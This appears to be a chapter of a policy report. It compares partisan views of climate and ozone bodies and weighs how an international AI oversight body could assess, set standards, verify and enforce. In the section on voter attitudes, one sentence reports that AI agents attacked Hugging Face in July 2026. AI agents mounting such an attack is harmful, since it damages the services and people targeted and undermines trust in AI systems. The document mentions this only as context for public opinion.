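A smaller group of delegates negotiated the passage on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter behind it, complained to the heads of the working group that the delegates had deleted almost three-quarters of the text. He wrote that nearly all of them had rejected any sentence that clashed with their country's position in the climate talks, and he suggested that the result was a summary *by* policymakers.

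The rules protected accuracy, since the authors could have blocked a false statement, but they did not stop delegates from leaving out true ones, and few readers of a summary go on to the full report. The argument in Berlin was between richer and poorer countries, however, so it gives little support to voters who think the IPCC leans left.

### The standoff over the next reports

Governments are arguing over when the IPCC should publish its seventh set of reports. The next "global stocktake", the Paris Agreement's periodic review of progress on climate change, will end at a UN summit in late 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments met in Addis Ababa in October 2026 and failed, for the sixth meeting in a row, to agree on a timetable. They did reduce the options to four, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them.

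| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only options 1 and 4 would deliver all the reports before the 2028 summit. Even under those options, only the report on climate science would be out when the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

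Many rich countries and developing countries exposed to climate damage want the faster timetable. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of a later one. Both camps say they are defending good science. Opponents of the faster timetable say it would burden countries with few people to review drafts and leave too little time to fill gaps in the research. They also argue that fitting the reports to the stocktake would politicize the science. Russia and Saudi Arabia export oil and may have other reasons for delay, but this does not explain the position of India or Kenya.

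At a meeting in Lima in 2025, the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that governments do not normally negotiate the timetable for IPCC assessment reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. An earlier session in Hangzhou, which American envoys skipped, ran more than 30 hours over (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025*). In March 2026 governments also postponed a review of the IPCC's principles and procedures, due every five years.

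The dispute also nearly left the IPCC without a budget for 2027. At a resumed online session that ended early on 4 December 2026, governments agreed to fund that year's work but deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC said in a press release that work could continue on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called the release "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

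Consensus gives every government a reason to take part in the IPCC, but it also lets a few of them hold up its work. A body that gives governments this power may come to seem more politicized to the public, even if people's view of its ideology doesn't change.

### Trust in climate science by party and country

Pollsters rarely ask about the IPCC by name, so trust in climate scientists is the nearest available measure. In a 2016 Pew survey, 70% of liberal Democrats and 15% of conservative Republicans trusted climate scientists "a lot" to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. That 55-point gap is wider than any of the UN gaps reported earlier, though it compares only the more committed wing of each party.

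In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 the gap between them was more than 30 points, though the IPCC's procedures had hardly changed.

The split is also unusually strong in the United States. A 2018 study of 25 countries by the psychologist Matthew Hornsey and two colleagues found that the link between conservative views and scepticism about climate change was stronger and more consistent there than elsewhere, and weak in most of the other countries. The link tended to be stronger where emissions per person were higher, which suggests that economic interests matter.

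Dellmuth and Tallberg found a left–right split over climate bodies in the United States but not in Germany. Their chapter *Communication about Authority and Purpose* reports that information about an organization's procedures and performance had larger effects than information about its authority and purpose. That is encouraging for founders who design careful procedures, but voters depend on others to tell them about those procedures, and critics can do so too.

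Critics attacked the IPCC's procedures early on. In 1995 governments approved a summary stating that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. IPCC scientists then revised the underlying chapter, partly to take account of comments from governments. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz accused them in *The Wall Street Journal* of changing the text after scientists had accepted it. The scientists replied that the IPCC's rules required the revisions. Most readers could not tell whether this was true, so Seitz was able to use a procedure meant to show neutrality against the IPCC.

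### The American exits

The United States joined the UN climate convention under a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, and was the first industrialized country to do so, according to SEEC, a climate group of Democratic members of Congress. The Senate had approved it unanimously. Trump has since called global warming a "con job".

Dates for the exits are easy to confuse, because a country gives notice of withdrawal from a treaty a year before it takes effect.

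| Body | Notice or order | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, first exit | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020; the US rejoined on 19 February 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| UN climate convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 |
| IPCC | 7 January 2026 | "As soon as possible" |

The United Nations' treaty notice *United States of America* (2025) gives the dates of the second Paris exit. A later notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), gives those for the convention, to which the United States remains a party until the end of February 2027. Trump ordered the departures from the convention and the IPCC in the same memorandum, the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC is not a treaty, so no notice period applies to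 it.

The White House fact sheet on the order said that many of the 66 bodies on the list promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The White House did not single out the IPCC's reports or procedures when it explained the order. The administration treated the IPCC, which only assesses evidence, the same way as the convention, where governments negotiate commitments. Limiting a body to assessment may not protect it if politicians see it as part of a larger cause they reject.

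Congress did not vote on any of these exits. Their timing is not evidence that voters demanded them, since Trump had campaigned against climate policy for years and Republican opinion had turned long before.

### How the ozone treaty works

In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research on the ozone layer but set no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later, first on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. It now has 198 parties, including the European Union.

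Expert panels advise the parties on the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of replacing harmful chemicals. Governments request these assessments and decide how to respond, but do not approve the panels' reports line by line. When scientists identify a greater danger, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without another round of ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. American senators have therefore had relatively few occasions to vote on the treaty.

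The parties do not always follow the panels' advice. In 2026 the technology and economics panel first estimated that poorer countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that, at a meeting in Bangkok, the American delegation objected that the panel was "costing out scenarios that are maximalist" and several other donors also asked for more realistic figures. In November the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The negotiation was hard, but it was about costs rather than the panel's honesty.

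The parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to help poorer countries meet the protocol's limits. Developing countries also got extra time to comply. The United States has paid about a quarter of the money that has gone into the fund since it began, and *5 things to know about Trump’s attacks on the Montreal Protocol* (Schonhardt, 2025) describes how American manufacturers gain when those countries buy replacement equipment.

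Countries that stay outside the Montreal Protocol or break its rules can lose trade in the chemicals it controls. In 2025 the parties suspended trade with North Korea in one group of ozone-depleting chemicals, the first time they had done so. The threat of losing trade makes it hard for a country to profit from staying out while others bear the cost, and it gives companies that sell the replacements a reason to support enforcement.

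Industry's interests changed as substitutes appeared. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years but came to support international limits in 1986, when it was developing alternatives. It could then expect the treaty to create a market for them, which gave it a commercial reason to support limits even without environmental motives.

The ozone treaty's results are unusually clear. The Ozone Secretariat, which handles its daily business, says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists can also check governments' reports against air measurements, and they have found more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere than reported emissions can explain. In November 2026 the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data, so detecting the discrepancy did not lead quickly to enforcement.

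### The Senate's vote on Kigali

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the refrigerants that replaced the older chemicals, do not harm the ozone layer but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them. The Kigali Amendment is therefore a climate agreement inside an ozone treaty, and Republicans' response to it is a test of whether they reject anything to do with climate.

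The Senate approved it on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Newspapers described the vote as bipartisan, and the names in the Congressional Record show how far that was true:

| Senators voting | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and allied independents | 48 | 0 |
| Republicans | 21 | 27 |

Most Republicans who voted were opposed. But the amendment needed two-thirds of the 96 votes cast, or 64, so it could not have passed without at least 16 Republican votes.

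Congress had already settled much of the disagreement in 2020, when it passed a law to reduce HFCs by 85% by 2036, which Trump signed as part of a large spending package. Shelley Moore Capito, then the senior Republican on the environment committee, told the Senate she was voting yes because this law already gave the government all the powers it needed and ratification would add none (Capito 2022, *Treaty Document No. 117-1*). Business groups lobbied for ratification, and industry estimated that it would support 33,000 new American manufacturing jobs.

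Senators also voted 96 to 0 to declare that China is not a developing country and to require the State Department to propose removing it from the treaty's list of such countries. Many of them still voted against the treaty, including John Barrasso, who had chaired the environment committee when it handled the 2020 law. The cost to American industry was the same with or without ratification, so some of the 27 opponents were probably objecting to the international commitment or to the treaty's treatment of China.

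Kigali has done well so far. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. American support is less secure. During Trump's first term, a group of Republicans asked him to send the amendment to the Senate, but he never did (Washington Examiner's *Senate ratifies treaty to curb emissions of greenhouse gas refrigerants* (2022)). In 2025 he proposed cancelling money for the Montreal Protocol, and in May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed exempting some refrigerated transport from HFC rules. But the January 2026 list of bodies the United States is to leave does not include the ozone treaty.

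### Why climate became partisan and ozone mostly did not

Institutional design does not explain much of the difference. The IPCC's rules are the same for Germans and Americans, and they were much the same in 1998 and 2008, yet the partisan gap opened mainly in the United States and mainly between those years. The ozone panels give governments less control over their texts and have met less hostility, so line-by-line approval is neither sufficient nor necessary for support from both parties. The ozone treaty won acceptance even though its limits are binding and its trade rules have consequences.

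Cost explains more of the difference between the two cases. The few companies that made CFCs could sell the replacements, and most people kept their refrigerators and noticed little change. Cutting carbon emissions affects fuel, electricity, transport and whole regions that depend on coal or oil, and fossil fuel producers cannot switch to an equally profitable substitute. The Senate vote on the Kigali Amendment supports this explanation, because 21 Republicans voted for a climate measure that industry wanted. But most Republicans voted no although a domestic law already imposed the cost, so cost cannot be the whole explanation.

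Public attention is a weaker explanation for why climate agreements divided the parties more than ozone agreements did. Few Americans followed the HFC law or the Kigali vote, which probably made it easier for Republican senators to vote yes. Attention can make a party dispute worse, but the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 was major news around the world, and the Senate still approved the Montreal Protocol in 1988 with no votes against.

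The remaining explanation is that party leaders took sides on climate but not on ozone. Reagan signed the ozone treaty and praised it as "a model of cooperation". The climate convention also began with the support of a Republican president and a unanimous Senate, so early support from both parties did not guarantee that it would last. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Later that year, the Kyoto Protocol set binding emission cuts for rich countries only. President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001, and Republican leaders increasingly opposed climate policy itself.

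This order of events suggests that leaders responded to costs as well as shaping opinion. Germany offers a partial check because it also has heavy industry and high emissions. Its conservative chancellors Helmut Kohl and Angela Merkel supported international climate agreements, and in Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment, ideology had no clear effect on Germans' confidence in international bodies. This fits the view that cost gives leaders a reason to oppose a body, and that whether they oppose it determines whether voters divide by party. But Germans may differ from Americans in other ways, such as their general support for international cooperation.

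Comparing ozone and climate can show that a feature is not sufficient or not necessary for an outcome, but it can't show how much each cause contributed, because the two cases differ in cost, leadership, attention and design. They also differ in other ways, such as how easily people could picture the harm, since skin cancer was a more familiar danger than a rise in average temperature.

### Does AI resemble ozone or climate?

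| Point of comparison | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval of expert findings | No | Yes, of summaries | No, for the UN panel |
| Who bears the cost of limits | A few chemical producers | Most industries and households | A few developers at first, then perhaps many users |
| Substitute that industry can sell | Yes | Only partly | None that clearly replaces the most capable models |
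| Public attention | High in the 1980s, low now | High | High for AI, low for the bodies |
| Party leaders' positions in the US | Mostly supportive or silent | Opposed to each other | Not yet fixed |

The UN scientific panel on AI is designed more like the ozone panels than the IPCC, because governments do not edit its findings. But the ozone panels advise parties to a treaty with binding limits, and AI has no such treaty. Scientists can also check for cheating on the ozone limits by sampling the air without anyone's permission, but they cannot measure from outside what a company is training on its computers. Customs officers can look for cylinders of refrigerant much more easily than for a copied model.

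The cost of AI rules would depend on what a body required. Requiring the few leading developers to report incidents or accept safety tests would resemble the early ozone limits, since few firms would pay and most users would notice nothing. A cap on model capabilities would be closer to climate policy, because it would affect companies throughout the economy that expect to use more capable models. Ozone limits also had the advantage that chemical companies could earn money from replacement chemicals. AI developers would gain in a similar way only if customers or regulators demanded safer systems and some firms could supply them sooner than their rivals.

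AI already attracts public attention, but most of the bodies that assess it are little known. Their obscurity may help them for a while, as it helped the Kigali Amendment.

AI differs most from the climate and ozone cases in party leadership. Trump has rejected AI guardrails in public while American officials discuss them with China, so Republican voters have no consistent cue to follow. Support from both parties now would help, but the climate convention had it in 1992 and lost it once binding cuts were proposed. For an AI body, the harder test is likely to come when it first demands a significant sacrifice.

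## Choosing the tasks and powers of an AI body

How much an AI body can ask of governments and companies depends on the tasks and powers its founders give it. Polls suggest that voters on the left and the right would accept fairly strict rules on AI. The American and Chinese governments would accept only much weaker rules from an international body. Voters may follow their leaders once those leaders start arguing about a particular body.

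### What voters accept before leaders take sides

The best evidence on voters comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025 the two political scientists surveyed 14,239 adults, about 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI: three pairs on AI at work, three on policing and three on war. The proposals varied at random in their aim (protecting people from harm or strengthening innovation), who wrote them (governments or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally).

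People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a difference of 12 percentage points. This difference understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. The result implies that about 60% of people chose safety when the aims differed. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large, and they varied by country.

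| Country | Preferred aim | Preferred authors | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
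| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

People preferred international rules in every country surveyed except China and the United States, the two countries an AI body most needs. Across the whole sample, this preference was strongest for military AI, which is outside the UN panel's remit.

Left–right ideology did not predict whether people wanted AI regulated, and left-leaning and right-leaning people differed only modestly over whether governments or firms should write the rules. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three economic questions (on income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government) and did not ask about party. They also combined the seven countries for this comparison, so opposite patterns in different countries could have cancelled out, as they may have done in the earlier 38-country analysis.

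Views on sovereignty mattered more. The researchers asked whether people's country should work with others on global problems even if that meant giving up some sovereignty. Those who disagreed had almost no preference for international rules. Chicago Council polls show that this question divides the parties in the United States. American voters could therefore agree on safety across party lines and still split by party over an international body that promotes it.

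The experiment also did not name a specific body or tell participants which party or politician supported which proposal, so it measured opinion before any cues from political elites. It took place before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an attack that may have made people more worried about AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs than among people with none of these. The officials and experts who would found an AI body mostly belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much safety matters to everyone else.

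### American polls by party

American polls do ask about party. The first four rows of the table come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of 1,202 adults that used the programme's usual briefings. The fifth comes from a Vanderbilt University poll reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), and the last from The Fulcrum, an American news site.

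| Proposal | Date | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release, for AI that makes important decisions about people | July–August 2025 | 84% | 81% |
| Government power to audit such AI and require fixes | July–August 2025 | 82% | 78% |
| Companies must tell the government how they trained such AI | July–August 2025 | 77% | 76% |
| A treaty banning autonomous weapons, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it | July–August 2025 | 75% | 77% |
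| Regulating AI in general | Published March 2026 | 61% | 56% |
| An international agency that sets standards for large-scale AI and inspects | Probably 2024 | 71% | 84% |

Most of these differences could be due to chance. The exception is the proposal closest to a general AI oversight body, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. That proposal had a partisan gap of 13 points, though a large majority of Republicans still backed it.

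Support for the weapons treaty showed no such gap, even though the question mentioned the UN, which most Republicans dislike. Respondents may have judged the ban and paid little attention to the agency. CISSM, the University of Maryland centre that houses the programme, reports that 74% to 81% found the arguments for the treaty convincing. Overall support was 74%, down from 81% in 2024.

Other polls have found support for a cautious approach to AI. In a Fox News survey of registered voters, eight in ten preferred careful development of AI to rushing to stay ahead of countries like China, but they were divided over who should regulate it (Balara 2025). The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covers a poll in which 71% preferred mandatory testing of AI models and 17% preferred voluntary testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules,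 commissioned that poll, so its wording is worth checking before relying on the figures.

An AI body that dealt with jobs as well as safety would probably start with a wider partisan gap than one that dealt only with safety. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed American citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

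The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, argues that AI decided few contests outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly. These are domestic issues, so the results make national AI laws more likely but are little evidence of whether voters want an international body. The president also still conducts the country's diplomacy.

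### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration has stated the sovereignty objection most fully. In September 2025, when the UN launched its Global Dialogue, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Only the United States pushed back, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The administration was open to some cooperation. In the same week, Trump proposed using AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons and hoped the UN would play "a constructive role". NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* quotes a State Department statement in favour of international approaches that promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

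Kratsios gave a longer argument at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve particular people, and described joining international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He also argued that a focus on speculative risks slows competition, and called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

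Trump himself made the comparison with climate on 22 September 2026, when he told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that people who had predicted disaster from global warming were "now saying that AI is going to kill us all" (Borenstein 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The Justice Department would watch AI instead, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He invited Republicans to group warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, which many of them already reject. All the polls above predate the speech, so they can't show whether Republicans have followed him.

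The next day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI. Kratsios told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Taken literally, his statement accepts international talks on AI but rules out giving an international body authority over it.

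Later events fit that reading, as the administration has moved towards dealing directly with its main rival and not towards the UN. Trump agreed to the direct line with China for AI incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, he also said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

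China supports global governance of AI in principle. At the UN in 2025, it sided with developing countries and asked that every country be able to take part. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that its ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked unnamed powers at the Security Council for seeking "digital hegemony" and said all countries should be free to choose their AI technology. That freedom is hard to reconcile with limits on what anyone may build. When leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September 2025, neither China nor the United States joined them (Roytburg 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan 2026), a Chinese news agency report, says Russia's envoy wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus.

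American conservatives also object that China would dominate any world body. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in China. A commentary in the Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), observes that China put "World" in the name and left out the United States. American voters may soon have to distinguish this organization from other international AI bodies.

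### Objections about companies, weapons and poorer countries

Critics on the left worry more about companies. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, wants the public to own half of the largest American AI companies and objects to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the technology's future (Cervantes 2026, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). Critics could make the same objection to a body that relies on those companies for information and expertise, or to one that the companies asked for. The heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, both urged the Security Council to agree on common standards.

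Another complaint concerns military use. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the Council in November 2026 that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability" for killing in war, and called again for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). People who share this concern think a body that covers only civilian AI leaves out the worst danger. Governments with advanced armies want military AI left out, and the United States, Russia, Britain, India, South Korea and Israel have not backed a ban on autonomous weapons.

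Poorer countries fear exclusion. Advanced chips, computing power and AI skills are concentrated mainly in the United States and China (Chatham House 2026, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*). In Geneva in July 2026 an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer poorer countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that the UN is always "the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). In other words, the UN can't give poorer countries power that its strongest members refuse to share.

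Left and right share some of the concerns behind these objections. Kratsios also warned in New Delhi that safety rules entrench established companies and isolate developing countries, and the left makes the same complaints about the companies themselves. Founders of an AI body who address these concerns well, for instance by exempting small developers from fees and paperwork, may win some support on both sides. Disagreements over sovereignty are harder to resolve, because one side objects to the same powers that the other wants the body to have.

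### Assessing evidence

A body that only assesses evidence takes very little power from states. They lose some control over what the public hears about risks, and they may have to explain why they ignored a finding. The IPCC and the ozone panels are the precedents, and the IPCC has come under political attack despite its limited role.

The objection here concerns tone and purpose. Kratsios complained that the UN's Global Dialogue has a "general atmosphere of fear", and Trump's climate comparison targeted people who issue warnings, whatever powers they have. The UN panel released its first brief the day before Guterres called at the General Assembly for more oversight of AI, so a voter could easily see the panel's science and the secretary-general's policy as one campaign.

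None of the polls above asked about a scientific panel, so support across parties is inferred from the low cost of the task. Conservatives may assume that such a panel leans left, as they seem to with other new international bodies. A more likely failure is that few people will hear of the panel's findings, as happened with the WHO's advice on travel bans.

### Setting standards

A state gives up more to a standard-setting body if the standards are binding, because they take away a choice that parliaments usually make. Under voluntary standards, a government can still set its own rules, though its companies may feel pressure from customers abroad to comply.

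Aviation offers a compromise, in which an international body sets standards and national regulators supply much of the pressure to comply. Guterres named aviation among the industries that earned trust because governments held manufacturers to account. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards under a 1944 treaty, and a country that can't or won't meet one must notify the organization of the difference. The American regulator checks whether other countries' aviation authorities meet the standards. If one fails, the regulator can bar that country's airlines from adding routes to the United States.

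AI standards could work in the same way. A government could depart from a testing standard, but only openly, and others could refuse to license models that had not passed. American power would then help to enforce the standard rather than oppose it. The arrangement works in aviation partly because countries can refuse to let planes land. AI models can reach users over the internet without such permission, so national regulators would have less leverage.

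The likely objections are slower innovation and capture by companies. At the Security Council, Altman asked for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, and Amodei asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Their companies know the most about such tests but would also have to take them, and could favour tests that they already pass and that newer rivals can't afford. The 2025 poll suggests that both parties like the idea of mandatory tests, but the question was about tests by the American government. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wants a single set of global standards from the G20, but no pollster seems to have asked Americans about tests that Washington did not write.

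### Verifying

Verification requires inspectors to see things that a government or company would otherwise hide, and some inspectors will come from rival countries. Conservatives who distrust China would object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, and China would have the same worry about American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

The IAEA's history shows that it is much easier to check that a country's declaration is accurate than to check that it is complete. Countries declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside the facilities it declared. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places, but each country decides whether to accept it.

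Republican senators have accepted intrusive inspection before. In April 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends inspectors to military and commercial sites, by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted yes, and the American chemical industry supported it. Two years later the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, with only four Republicans in favour. Its opponents argued, among other things, that monitors could miss small explosions. The Republican Party has changed a great deal since these votes, but they suggest that senators will ask whether inspectors could detect violations of an AI agreement.

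Polling on the IAEA-style agency is the only direct evidence of support by party, and it shows high Republican support, at 71%. But most respondents had probably never thought about foreign inspectors, which a hostile campaign would quickly bring up.

### Enforcing

An enforcement body needs the most legitimacy, because it can penalize a government that loses a dispute. Enforcement also draws objections from several sides at once. Conservatives can object to foreign officials punishing American firms, while critics on the left and in poorer countries can object that the penalties will fall on weak states and spare strong ones.

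That second complaint is well founded. The IAEA can't punish anyone, and it refers serious breaches to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a penalty. If an AI body relied on the Security Council too, the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, could protect their own developers. The ozone treaty avoided this problem by letting its members suspend trade in the controlled chemicals. A similar rule for AI might restrict sales of advanced chips, but the few countries that make them already use export controls for their own purposes.

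In the 2025 poll, three-quarters of each party supported the weapons treaty with a UN agency "in charge of monitoring and enforcement". So most American voters do not object to international enforcement in itself. They may object when the penalty falls on a company they admire or a president they support, which a poll about a general ban can't measure.

### Three ways to limit a mandate

Founders can make any of these tasks more acceptable by limiting the body's mandate in scope or time, or by leaving it to national governments to give its decisions legal force.

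**A narrow mandate.** Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes the major powers as beginning to converge on catastrophic risks. For the talks between Washington and Beijing, MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recommends exchanging technical practices without negotiating a deal, and keeping export controls and open-source policy out of the discussions.

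A body with narrow tasks offends fewer interests, but people in the four-country survey still judged specialized organizations by ideology. A narrow body also attracts fewer members. The bloc of developing countries wants computing power and a share of the benefits, and a body concerned only with catastrophes offers it little. Agreeing on a ban also does not solve the problem of verification. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and in 2001 the Bush administration rejected a plan to add checks, arguing that it would endanger national security and business secrets.

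A review date makes it easier for a sceptical government to join, because it knows when it can reconsider. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Founders should decide what happens if members can't agree at the review. Opponents must assemble a majority to end a body that continues by default, but they need only block renewal if it expires by default. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed a single extension and expired in February 2026.

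In the years before a review, staff who need votes for renewal also have a reason to avoid findings that would annoy a large member, and avoiding them would raise perceived politicization. A long interval between reviews, perhaps eight or ten years, reduces that incentive and makes it less likely that one American president controls both the founding and the review.

**National implementation.** The international body agrees on the rules, and each country turns them into law and applies them. This partly meets the demand by both Kratsios and the Russian envoy for national control. It also means the public deals with a familiar agency, which helps where voters trust that agency more than a foreign body. The Kigali vote suggests that this approach works best when the domestic law comes first.

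However, each country can weaken the law it passes to carry out a treaty. The American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The Senate may require such a clause before it approves a treaty. Governments regard the leading AI developers as national assets, so a president could use a similar clause to block inspections at nearly every site worth inspecting.

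### An example: checking large training runs or forbidding them

Developers build an AI model through a training run, which involves a huge number of calculations on specialized chips. An agreement could cover every run of more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That threshold comes from a 2023 order by President Biden's administration that required American developers to report their largest runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so even a national reporting rule has changed with the party in power.

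The body that runs the agreement could, for example, be verify-only or licensing. In the verify-only version, developers declare where and when a run will happen, how large it is and which safety tests they will perform. Inspectors check these declarations and publish whether they were true. In the licensing version, the body does all this and may also forbid a run it considers too dangerous.

Checking the size of a run needs only a little arithmetic:

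calculations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of top speed used × seconds

Suppose a developer declares that it ran 50,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, at 40% of top speed for 60 days. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run used about 2 × 10²⁶ calculations and falls under the agreement. An inspector who counts the chips and confirms the dates, but can't check how hard the chips worked, knows only that the run used at most 5.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. To narrow that range, the inspector needs power records or the chips' operating logs, but these may reveal how the developer works.

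Inspectors at the declared site would not see a second training run elsewhere, the same kind of problem the IAEA faced in Iraq. Chip sales records and unusual electricity use could point to one. A developer could also avoid detection by training a smaller model on a larger model's answers, because this can transfer much of the larger model's ability with far fewer calculations.

The licensing version has all these difficulties, and the body would also have to decide what counts as too dangerous. Developers can't fully predict what a model will do before they train it, so the body would have to judge from earlier models and planned safeguards. Its members would then vote or delegate the decision to experts, and someone would hear appeals.

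| Objection | Verify-only body | Body that may also forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Foreign inspectors visit domestic sites | Foreigners can stop a domestic project |
| Chinese influence | China may learn about American computing capacity | China may vote on American models, and the reverse |
| Slower innovation | Paperwork and visits | Delays, and some projects never start |
| Company capture | Companies supply most of the facts | Leading companies may press for refusals that hold back rivals |
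| Military use | Secret military runs escape the check | The same gap, and a reason to relabel civilian runs as military |
| Exclusion of poorer countries | They get information but no computing power | They may lose the chance to catch up |

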